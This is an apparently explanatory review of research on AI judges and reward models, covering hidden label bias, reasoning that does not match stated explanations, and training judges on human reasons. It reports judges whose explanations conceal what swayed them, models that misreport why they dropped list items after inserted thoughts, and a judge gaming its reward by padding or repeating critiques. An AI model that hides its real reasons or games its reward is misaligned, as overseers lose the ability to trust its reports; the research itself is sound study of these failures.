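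*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The judges again gave their verdict first. Some judges mentioned the labels, but not reliably when the labels affected the verdict. The shift in the table is the change in how often the judge chose the first text when the two texts' labels were swapped.

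| Judge, texts and label | Shift | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories, date | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories, education | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B, answers, date | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B, answers, date | 32 points | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, answers, ethnicity | 0 points | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B, answers, ethnicity | −3 points | 46% |

Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in nearly half of its explanations, though ethnicity hardly affected its verdicts, while Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date but followed it most of the time. Openly acknowledging the date did not remove the bias when Gemma and Qwen judged answers. Judges also mentioned labels less often for stories, where quality is more a matter of taste. Averaged over all judges and labels, 2% of explanations mentioned the label for stories and 10% for answers, while the shift was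 about 23 points for stories and 18 for answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint while reasoning independently, or mention it only to reject it. The paper used another model to detect whether the reasoning credited the hint with influencing the answer. Human annotators agreed with only 36% of the cases gpt-oss-20b flagged, compared with 80% of those GPT-4o flagged. Published acknowledgment rates therefore depend partly on which model is used as the detector.

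### The same facts, opposite reasons

Marioriyad and colleagues chose their labels in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a method that searches for influences nobody has thought of. They applied it to seven models that made decisions on job, loan and university applications, a task close to direct assessment. The method works as follows:

1. A language model reads about 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision, such as fluency in Spanish.
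2. For each attribute, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that has the attribute and one that lacks it.
3. The model under test reasons about both versions and decides.
4. If the decisions flip significantly more often in one direction, the attribute has an influence. If the reasoning cites the attribute as a justification in at most 30% of the flipped cases, the team counts it as an unverbalized bias.

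In one case, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion led Claude Sonnet 4 to change its decision on a loan, even though the finances were identical. In the rejection, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and in the approval it wrote that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 extra approvals. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

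Each explanation would seem reasonable on its own, since debt is a fair reason to refuse a loan and good credit is a fair reason to grant one. The bias shows only when the two are compared. But the example doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the decision. The sentence about religion may have changed how the model described the debt, and that description may then have produced the decision.

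The effects were modest, ranging from 2.7 to 5.1 points in the hiring test. Models also often stated what influenced them. Of the attribute-model combinations that did not count as unverbalized biases, the team classed 83% as cases where the model gave the attribute as a reason.

### Cue invariance and evidence before scoring

*Faithful or Fabricated?* sets out a standard that covers both the verdict and the explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if changing an irrelevant cue, while the texts stay fixed, changes neither:

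P(verdict | texts, cue) = P(verdict | texts)

E[φ(explanation) | texts, cue] = E[φ(explanation) | texts]

Here E is the average and φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as whether its wording favors the summary that the label favors. The researchers call cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge that always answered "tie" and always gave the same reason would satisfy both equations.

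They tested five judges, each on 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two annotators who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a good judge should have had little preference. The labels credited one summary to a language model and the other to older software that extracts sentences. There were five conditions:

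- **Blind:** the judge sees no labels.
- **Truth:** summary 1 carries the language-model label and summary 2 the software label. For the paraphrases, this is "true" in name only.
- **Flip:** the two labels swap places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry badges that sound credible but contain no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and decides again.

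The researchers compared three ways of judging pairs of summaries. The plain judge chose a summary and briefly explained why. The criterion-guided judge had instructions to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third method, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, each with a supporting quotation, and gave no verdict. The program then locked the notes, and the judge used only them to score both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The totals decided the winner.

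In the sore-throat example, the notes would have to quote the long answer's suggestion to try the leftover pills, so the judge would have that quotation in its context when it scored safety.

| Result, range over five judges | Plain | Criterion-guided | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71% to 84% | 82% to 94% |
| Verdicts revised after the labels were corrected | 76% to 85% | 76% to 82% | 5% to 22% |
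| Verdicts that moved towards a padded summary | 4% to 11% | 9% to 14% | 0% to 2% |
| Verdicts that moved towards a more confident summary | 4% to 11% | 8% to 14% | 0% to 2% |
| Explanations that echoed the padding | 30% to 55% | 48% to 70% | 15% to 26% |

Naming the criteria made judges more susceptible to length and confident tone than asking for a plain verdict did. A criterion such as completeness lets a judge reward extra length, as "is thorough" did on the sore-throat checklist. The researchers suggest that a fluency criterion lets a judge reward a confident tone in the same way. Having judges record quotations before scoring nearly eliminated both effects.

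### Problems with the experiment

The judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers report neither confidence intervals nor repeated runs. They also describe the judge as writing notes and scores before its verdict, but the output format in the printed criterion-guided prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. If the judges followed that format, the poor results show the effect of listing criteria in a prompt, not of reasoning through them.

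One of the paper's main measures also exaggerates the differences. It is a fraction:

anchoring = shift towards the cue / (shift towards the cue + shift away from it + shift into ties)

If a judge that never calls ties goes from choosing the padded summary 50% of the time to 51%, the shift towards the cue is 0.01 and the other two shifts are 0, so anchoring is 1, the maximum. Criterion-guided judges scored 0.90 to 0.97 on anchoring for padding and plain judges scored 0.35 to 0.70, but the actual shifts in the table overlap.

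The results for labels are even harder to interpret. Without labels, the plain Mistral judge chose summary 1 in 550 of 1,000 pairs. With labels, it chose summary 1 in all 1,000, whether the labels were "true" or flipped. Qwen and Zephyr also each gave the same counts under both labelings. A judge that favored language models would have changed its choices when the labels were flipped, so these judges seem to have reacted to the presence of labels and not to their meaning.

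This also casts doubt on the high revision rates. Mistral chose summary 1 every time under either labeling, yet it revised 76% of its verdicts when the labels were corrected, which the labels alone can't explain. The correction itself may have prompted the change, if the judge treated it as evidence that its first verdict was wrong. The revision rate would then measure how readily a judge changes its verdict when corrected.

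The evidence-first results are harder to interpret because a judge that calls nearly every pair a tie has few preferences for a cue to change. But ties alone gave little protection. The criterion-guided judges called 71% to 84% of pairs ties without labels and only 8% to 22% with the "true" labels, while the evidence-first judges stayed at 82% to 93%. The annotators also called almost every pair a tie, so the evidence-first verdicts were probably right. The paper does not show how well each method picks the better summary when one is better, and an overcautious judge would do badly at that.

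A few of the published numbers look wrong. The paper measures how much explanations changed while the verdict stayed the same, on a scale where 0 means identical, 0.5 unrelated and 1 opposite. With labels, the reported change is 0.75 to 0.81 for every judge. That would make the explanations closer to opposite than to unrelated, which is very unlikely when they explain the same verdict on the same texts. In another table, one set of results for Zephyr repeats Gemma's and does not match Zephyr's own counts.

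Writing evidence first is still a sensible precaution, because once the notes are locked, the judge can't rewrite them to suit a preference it forms later. But a biased judge can select its quotations unfairly. The printed prompts keep the labels next to the summaries while the judge writes its notes, so a label can influence which passages it quotes. Removing the labels would be safer when the developer knows about them.

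### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the weaker judges often became much less consistent on hard comparisons when they didn't write explanations. The written analysis therefore evidently affected their verdicts, rather than only justifying verdicts already settled. The strongest judges may have been able to settle the same comparisons without writing anything.

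Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied a shortcut in some evaluation software, which saves computation by reading the verdict from the probabilities for the judge's first token instead of having the judge write a reply. This is a problem because judges do not always open with a verdict. Three Qwen3 judges opened with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini did so on fewer than 3%.

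On the 924 pairs where a judge did not open with a verdict, the researchers compared the verdict it was forced to give early with the one it gave after writing. When the two answers swapped places, the early verdict switched to the other answer 89.7% of the time and the later one 47.5% of the time. A judge that always chose whichever answer came first would switch every time, and one that chose at random would switch half the time. The early verdicts therefore mostly reflected position bias. Writing removed most of that bias, but the later verdicts were only about as consistent as random choices.

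The judge had not opened with a verdict on these pairs, which are probably harder than average. Across all pairs, forcing an early verdict changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions. Judges rarely reversed an opening verdict in the text that followed, doing so on 0% to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge.

### Editing the reasoning

Most experiments that edit reasoning use tasks other than judging. The closest to pairwise comparison is in *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), where a model chose the better of two actions in ALFWorld, a simulated household. In 400 cases, the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale for the worse action. The original model followed it 81.75% of the time and chose correctly 2.25%. After training, the model followed the wrong rationale 28.25% of the time and chose correctly 50.75%.

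The trained model was right 86.5% of the time with its own reasoning and 80.75% of the time with none. By that measure, the reasoning decided few of its choices, yet inserting a wrong rationale lowered its accuracy by more than 35 points. Removing the reasoning tests only whether the model needs it, so the small drop doesn't show whether a false rationale can change its choice.

The experiment also shows that two things developers want, accurate verdicts and informative reasons, can conflict. A judge is more accurate when it ignores a bad argument in its own reasoning, but readers then learn less from its written reasons about how it reached the verdict.

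Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, had three reasoning models write lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a thought into the model's reasoning that it should leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. Some thoughts included an absurd reason, hatred of humans, and others a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. When the model left out the item, they asked it why.

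| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, absurd reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Admitted absurd reason | Admitted plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, but the explanations that followed usually concealed this, for example by citing a preference for a diversity of fields. So a model's reasoning can drive its answer while a later explanation misreports that reasoning. The short justification printed under a reasoning judge's verdict may therefore not match the reasoning in its long chain of thought.

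The inserted thoughts were as much instructions as arguments, which may be why they worked so well. A sentence that only praised the worse answer might not sway a judge.

In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) edited the reasoning of five small models in a test of social stereotypes. Inserting unbiased thoughts that the model itself had written generally made its answers fairer, and inserting biased ones made them less fair. Unbiased thoughts from another model helped less. Without editing, the correlation between biased thoughts and biased answers was below 0.6. That figure may understate the link, because the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased and used Llama 3 70B to label the thoughts.

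*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examines a further weakness of inserted text. If the model would never have written the inserted sentence, its reaction may be poor evidence of how it normally reasons. In decision-making tasks, such edits had small and unstable effects. The alternative is resampling, which means cutting the reasoning at some point, having the model write the rest many times, and comparing the outcomes.

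An experimenter could cut off the sore-throat judge's reasoning just before the judge calls the long answer more caring, then generate 100 continuations. If the long answer wins 80% of the time when that point appears and 40% when it doesn't, the point probably affects the verdict. The same point may reappear later in different words, so the experimenter has to keep resampling until it no longer does.

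### Verdicts settled before the first word

When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the verdict usually just restates the conclusion of the reasoning. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) used the probabilities at the verdict token to try to measure how close a judge came to choosing a different verdict. This did not work, because the written reasoning had already settled the verdict. The same effect pushed the labels in Constitutional AI towards 0 or 1. Experimenters therefore learn little from checking that a verdict agrees with the final sentence of the reasoning, and the important question is how the judge arrived at that sentence.

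Researchers can look for an early decision in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads the prompt. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple probe for yes-or-no questions. It records the activations at the last token before the reasoning begins, then averages them separately for the examples that end in yes and those that end in no. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

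w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations point along *w*. If this measurement predicts the final answer well, the activations contain information about that answer before the model writes a word.

Predicting a decision from a model's activations doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect on it, because a probe could also predict the result of genuine reasoning when the question is easy. A stronger test changes the activations and checks whether the decision changes too. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to decisions about whether to call an external tool. A probe predicted the decision with high confidence, in some cases before any reasoning. Shifting the activations along the direction associated with the decision flipped the behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and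 the benchmark. When the decision flipped, the reasoning often rationalized the new choice instead of resisting it.

The wide range suggests that early leanings matter a great deal in some settings and little in others. Making a tool call is also a simpler task than comparing two long answers. Even so, these results and the editing experiments together suggest that an early leaning shapes the reasoning, but the reasoning can still change the outcome.

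### Better verdicts from unfaithful reasons

Under a mixture, reasoning can improve accuracy even if many explanations are rationalizations. Let *q* be the share of verdicts that the reasoning decides, with the rest decided by a first impression. Then

accuracy = q × (accuracy of reasoning) + (1 − q) × (accuracy of first impressions)

Suppose an AI judge bases half of its verdicts on reasoning, which is right 90% of the time, and half on first impressions, which are right 70% of the time. Its accuracy is 80%, 10 points higher than with first impressions alone. Now suppose an author label changes 20 in 100 first impressions but none of the reasoned verdicts. The label then changes 10 in 100 verdicts overall, and the judge may cite accuracy and clarity as its reasons for every one of those 10. This judge is more accurate and less biased than one that uses only first impressions, but its explanations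 are misleading in half of the cases.

A judge can also reach the right verdict through a flawed critique. An accuracy gain like the one Jayarao and colleagues measured supports letting a judge reason, but it does not show that the stated reasons drive the verdict.

A plausible explanation is weak evidence of fairness because biased judges write plausible explanations too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) had a separate model read only a judge's explanation and infer which verdict it supported. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, 65.8% of the explanations still supported the judge's verdict. The figure is rough because human annotators agreed with the separate model on only 72% of the explanations they checked. But it shows that an explanation can support its verdict even when the verdict is wrong.

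Explanations are more useful for catching errors. *The Stability Trap* (2026) had judges repeatedly check whether texts followed instructions. The verdicts stayed the same more than 99% of the time, but the stated evidence varied. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, which shows that it can't count reliably. This doesn't prove that the judge made up its reasons after reaching a verdict, because both counts would pass a limit of 200 words.

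A plausible explanation is weak evidence that a judge is fair if biased judges write plausible explanations almost as often as fair ones do. Suppose one judge in five is biased, and that fair judges write a plausible explanation 98% of the time and biased judges 95% of the time. If each explanation is independent of the others, reading ten plausible ones raises the probability that a judge is fair from 80% to only about 85%. Suppose instead that an experimenter swaps the author labels on ten pairs, and that a fair judge keeps its verdict 95% of the time and a biased one 60%. Ten unchanged verdicts then raise the probability to more than 99%, but only for bias related to the author label.

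## Reward models trained to reason, and training on the reasons

Besides asking a judge to reason, which leaves the model unchanged, developers can train it so that it learns which kinds of reasoning lead to correct verdicts. This training usually rewards only the verdict, so a judge can receive full reward for a correct verdict even when its reasons are bad. Several teams have therefore started to reward the reasons as well.

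### A number or a critique

A conventional reward model reads a question and an answer and outputs a single number, *r*. It learns from pairs in which a person has marked the better answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard way of turning the difference between two scores into a probability, training minimizes

loss = −ln P(the preferred answer beats the other one) = ln(1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the preferred answer's score minus the other one's.

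If the model gives the short sore-throat answer a 2 and the long one a 1, the probability that the short one wins is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes them towards the right order.

The label doesn't include the person's reason for preferring an answer. Suppose the longer answer wins in 70% of the training pairs, only because careful writers also tend to write more. A model that can detect length but not carefulness lowers its average loss from 0.69 to 0.61 by scoring every longer answer 0.85 points higher. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about detail and polite tone in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. If most preferred answers share such a feature, the model may reward it even where it is irrelevant.

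Given a question and two answers, together called *x*, a generative reward model first writes out its reasoning as a critique *c*, drawn from P(*c* | *x*), and then draws a verdict *v* from P(*v* | *x*, *c*). The critique is meant to identify what matters in that comparison, and the verdict is meant to follow from it.

Two papers from 2024 helped establish the approach. *Generative Verifiers* treated grading as ordinary text prediction, so a model could reason in writing before judging a solution. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* kept the numerical score but had the model write a critique first. In 2025, DeepSeek-GRM also had the model write evaluation criteria for each question.

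Writing a critique does not always make a reward model more accurate. On the seven benchmarks that Wang, Wang and colleagues used, number-only models with 8 billion parameters averaged 66% to 69%, while two generative models with 7 billion parameters averaged 58% and 59%. Generative models with 32 billion parameters reached 70%, slightly below a number-only model with 70 billion. Reasoning helps more when the judge has something to work out. In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked judges whether solutions to hard mathematics problems were correct. Existing judges that reason at length were right 74% to 79% of the time, and the others 55% to 69%.

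Writing critiques also takes time. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured 0.015 seconds per comparison for a 7-billion-parameter model that outputs only a number, and 9.5 seconds for their own 8-billion-parameter model, which writes two rounds of analysis.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Most recent generative reward models learn by reinforcement learning on pairs with a known better answer:

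1. The judge reads the pair and writes several critiques, each ending in a verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues sample eight.
2. A program compares each verdict with the label. A correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. Some teams add a penalty for excessive length or for ignoring the required format.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the critique's advantage.
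4. Training makes every token in a critique with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in one with a negative advantage less likely. Limits on the size of each update keep the judge from changing too fast.

Suppose the label says that the short sore-throat answer is better, and the judge writes four critiques.

| Critique | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long answer suggests trying the leftover pills, which do nothing against a virus. | Short | 1 | +1 |
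| The short answer is better organized. | Short | 1 | +1 |
| The long answer is warmer and more complete. | Long | 0 | −1 |
| The long answer is wrong about the pills, but its tips on honey and rest are more useful. | Long | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces the critique that found the dangerous advice exactly as much as the one about organization. It also discourages every word of the last critique, including its correct remark about the pills.

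Over thousands of pairs, a reason unrelated to quality will lead to the wrong verdict about as often as the right one, so on average it receives less reward than a sound reason. But training can still reinforce a shortcut that works more often than chance. If better answers in the training data are usually well organized, the model is rewarded for praising organization, which is easier than checking facts.

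Such lucky successes are common when a judge chooses between two answers. Suppose half of a judge's critiques are sound and lead to the right verdict 95% of the time, while the other half are worthless and are right 50% of the time. Then 34% of the correct verdicts come with a worthless critique. In a mathematics problem with an open answer, a worthless argument might reach the right result only 1% of the time. By the same calculation, 1% of the correct results would then come with a worthless argument.

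### Branch-and-rethink

Jiao and colleagues kept the verdict-only reward but changed how the judge reads the answers. They argue that judges spread their attention over too many criteria and examine none of them closely. Their branch-and-rethink model works in two rounds. In the first, it picks one to three criteria from a fixed list that includes information accuracy, logical reasoning and safety, and notes the specific problems each answer has on those criteria. In the second, it rereads the answers with these notes and a list of priorities, then picks a winner. For factual and technical questions, the priorities are correctness first, then method, then presentation.

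For the sore-throat question, the judge might choose information accuracy and safety as its criteria, but not friendliness, note the suggestion about the leftover pills, and then reread both answers with that in mind.

The team trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The reward was 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for an incorrect one, and −100 for a reply in the wrong format. Both rounds used a reward based on the final verdict.

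RM-Bench, one of the team's three benchmarks, can measure style bias. At its easy level, the better answer also has the more elaborate style, meaning it is longer or has more formatting. At the normal level the styles match, and at the hard level the worse answer has the more elaborate style. A judge that ignored style would do about equally well at all three levels.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
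|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B, number only | 91.8% | 76.1% | 44.8% | 47.0 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B, number only | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to judge | 83.4% | 75.6% | 58.7% | 24.7 |
| RRM 32B, reasons in one round | 90.7% | 85.3% | 76.3% | 14.4 |
| Branch-and-rethink 8B | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 15.6 |
| Branch-and-rethink 14B | 92.0% | 88.1% | 77.6% | 14.4 |
| EvalPlanner 70B, plans its evaluation first | 81.1% | 80.8% | 84.3% | −3.2 |

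The number-only models score below chance when the worse answer looks better. The branch-and-rethink models do far better, but so does RRM, which reasons in a single round and has the same gap between the easy and hard levels as the 14B model. Most of the reduction in style bias therefore seems to come from trained reasoning in general rather than the second round. The comparison is loose because these models also differ in size and training data. EvalPlanner, which writes a free-form evaluation plan and then carries it out, shows no preference for elaborate style, though it is less accurate at the easy and normal levels.

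The second round improves accuracy a little. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the 14B model scored 84.2% with both rounds. It scored 83.3% when it did all the work in one round, 82.5% when it reread the answers without first choosing concerns, and 81.7% when it stopped after the first round. Adding a third or fourth round lowered accuracy, and Jiao and colleagues suspect that the judge then starts to report errors that aren't there. They did not break these variants down by level of difficulty, so they did not measure how rereading affects style bias.

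### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge picks the right answer for a bad reason. They used HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs for which human annotators had explained why they preferred one answer. Critiques were flawed in 26.1% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a reward model trained to reason. On mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with an invalid solution.

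In an example from the paper, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge calls both factually correct and prefers answer A for its structure. The human annotator also prefers A, but because B contains historical errors.

To identify flawed critiques, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the key arguments from the judge's critique and from the human one. A key argument is a reason strong enough to justify the choice by itself. If the human had found a fatal error, only that error counted. Two arguments matched if they made the same point about the same answer. The team then calculated

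F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the judge's arguments that match a human one, and recall is the share of the human arguments that the judge found. A critique counted as flawed if its F1 was 0.5 or lower.

This rule is strict. Suppose the human named one fatal error, and the judge found it but also gave two other key arguments. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5 and the critique counts as flawed. With only one extra argument, F1 would be 0.67 and the critique would pass. A judge with a valid reason that the human never mentioned would also fail, because "flawed" here means that a critique agrees too little with the human one, not necessarily that it is wrong.

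The team tested the method on 49 critiques that it had labelled by hand, and Gemini classified 45 of them correctly. When asked directly whether a critique was correct, without the human reasons, Gemini was right for 36 and GPT-4o-mini for only 13. Models are evidently much better at comparing two sets of reasons than at deciding whether reasons are sound. Gemini also scored its own critiques, so its low rate of flawed ones could partly reflect self-preference. Still, 4 errors in 49 cases are too few to account for rates of 26% to 44%.

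### Verdict-only training can make reasons worse

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured agreement with human reasons differently. They had GPT-5 split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate, specific reasons and drop vague ones. A judge had to list its five most important reasons, and another model matched these one-to-one with the human reasons. A judge's rationale consistency is the share of human reasons it recovers. The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4.

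One task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same answer as the human expert. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, and noted that the other answer exceeded the length limit and never named the game. o3-mini cited the emoji and clear labels as strengths, but gave none of the expert's reasons.

The researchers then trained a judge on verdicts alone. It became better at picking winners, but its explanations got worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on a new set of creative writing tasks. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, and comments about style alone also became more common.

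### Rewarding agreement with human reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues' remedy is to multiply two rewards:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × agreement with the human reasons

A judge earns a higher agreement score by putting the decisive points first. For each of the judge's reasons that matches a human one, the program calculates what share of the judge's list up to that point matches. It adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. If a human gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the score is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

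Wang, Wang and colleagues add a bonus instead. A wrong verdict scores 0, a right one 1, and a right one with a sound critique up to 2, depending on the weight of the bonus. The two rules score lucky verdicts differently. Suppose a human gave two reasons for preferring the short sore-throat answer, and the judge's critique about the pills matches one of them.

| Critique | Advantage, verdict only | Advantage, multiplied reward | Advantage, full bonus |
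|---|---|---|---|
| Pills do nothing against a virus; picks short | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Better organized; picks short | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Warmer and more complete; picks long | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| Wrong about the pills but more useful; picks long | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.90 |

With multiplication, a right verdict given for an unrelated reason gets no more reward than a wrong verdict. This removes the incentive for shortcuts, but it also penalizes a judge for giving a good reason that the annotator overlooked. With a bonus, a right verdict given for an unrelated reason still gets some reward. Neither rule rewards a correct remark in a critique that ends in the wrong verdict.

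The multiplied reward improved the judge's accuracy as well as its reasons. Average accuracy over RM-Bench and JudgeBench was 82.9% for Qwen3-14B, compared with 76.8% after the same training on verdicts alone, and 84.6% for Qwen3-30B, compared with 80.3%. One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on HelpSteer3, but on creative writing it reached only 0.25, barely above its level before training, so much of what the judge learned about giving reasons was specific to the kind of data it trained on.

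Human reasons are expensive to collect. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' training data, about 36,000 of 164,000 pairs had them. Giving the bonus only to those pairs worked worse than ignoring the reasons altogether, which the team attributes to inconsistent rewards. The team therefore trained an additional model to predict the bonus for the remaining pairs, and kept updating it as the judge's style of critique changed. For the 7B judge, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 63.4% with this method and 61.6% with verdicts alone. (The paper prints 64.8% for the method, but the seven results in its table average 63.4%.)

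The judge also learned to exploit the reward. When the team scored only recall, the judge wrote an excessive number of arguments, which made it more likely that some would match. When the team switched to F1, the judge eventually began repeating the same critique, which raised its score for reasons while its verdicts got worse. The team then instructed the scoring model to give zero to any critique that repeats itself. Since an AI model does the matching, training on reasons adds another judge that can also have biases.

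### Keypoints from human critiques

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to write something close to a checklist for the judge's own critique. An external model first turns 12,000 human critiques into lists of keypoints. From these, one helper model learns to write keypoints for new pairs of answers. Another learns to check whether a critique covers each keypoint correctly, misses it or gets it wrong. With *m* matches, *u* missing keypoints and *e* incorrect ones, the critique's score is

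score = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

Mistakes lower the score more than omissions do. A critique that matches two of four keypoints scores 0.67 if it omits the other two, but 0.57 if it omits one and gets one wrong. As in Wang, Wang and colleagues' method, the score is added as a bonus only when the verdict is correct.

EnGRICH also uses the keypoints when all the critiques for a pair end in the wrong verdict. These critiques all earn 0, so every advantage is 0 and the judge would learn nothing from the pair. EnGRICH therefore shows the judge the keypoints and what one of its critiques missed, without revealing the right verdict, and asks for a new attempt. If the new verdict is correct, the new critique replaces the old one, and training encourages it.

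The helpers are needed only during training. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen3-4B was 69.2% accurate, compared with 65.9% when trained on verdicts alone, and Gemma 3 12B was 70.3% accurate, compared with 67.4%. In the Gemma judge, 17.1% of correct verdicts had an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% without the bonus.

Li and colleagues also tested the two earlier methods with the same starting models, and neither clearly beat training on verdicts alone.

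| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Multiplied reward | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Bonus predicted by an additional model | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The multiplied reward was at a disadvantage here because it requires human reasons and could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs, while the bonus method used them all. These results suggest that the benefit of rewarding reasons depends considerably on how it is implemented. Each team also reports its largest gains for its own method.

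### Supervision without human explanations

Human reasons have a further weakness as a standard, which is that a valid critique may differ from them. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, propose DECERT, which judges whether a critique supports its verdict without comparing it to a reference explanation. It calculates three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Soundness:** a program breaks the critique into claims, and a model checks whether each claim has evidence behind it and follows from the claims before it. A claim is only as reliable as the weakest claim it depends on.
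- **Coverage:** a model that has not seen the critique lists up to six important differences between the answers. The score is the share of these that the critique addresses, weighted by importance.
- **Decision support:** the program checks whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, even if everything the critique left out favors the other answer.

For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If a critique shows only that the short sore-throat answer is better on correctness, then in the worst case the long answer is better on everything else, and the balance is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. The program rescales this to (1 − 0.40) / 2 = 0.30. If the critique also shows that the short answer follows the instructions better, the balance is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and the score is 0.60.

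The overall quality of a critique is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a high score on one cannot make up for a score near zero on another. The decision-support rule favors critiques that cover many criteria, which is nearly the opposite of the focus that branch-and-rethink encourages. It also undervalues a single decisive error. For example, an answer that gives dangerous medical advice should lose the comparison even if it is more complete and clearer than the other answer.

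Sun and colleagues collected eight judgments for each pair of answers, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and built training pairs from them. If some verdicts were wrong, they paired the best judgment with the worst, always ranking a right verdict above a wrong one. If all eight verdicts were right, they paired the best critique with the worst, but only if the difference in quality was large enough. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs were of this second kind, and a verdict-only method would have learned nothing from them. The team first trained the judge to imitate the best judgments, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

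The team tested for position bias on HelpSteer3 by showing each pair of answers in both orders.

| Judge | Right in the original order | Right in both orders | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 63.9% | 45.2% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DECERT | 73.0% | 60.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 65.2% | 53.6% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with DECERT | 71.5% | 62.9% | 81.4% |

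DECERT raised Llama's position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders, by 14.8 points without training on swapped answers. This is the paper's main result for position bias, but it combines accuracy with consistency. Llama's accuracy dropped by 18.7 points before training, and 13.0 after, when it also had to be right after the swap. So about 6 of the 14.8 points came from keeping more of its correct verdicts after the swap, and the other 9 from judging more pairs correctly in the first place.

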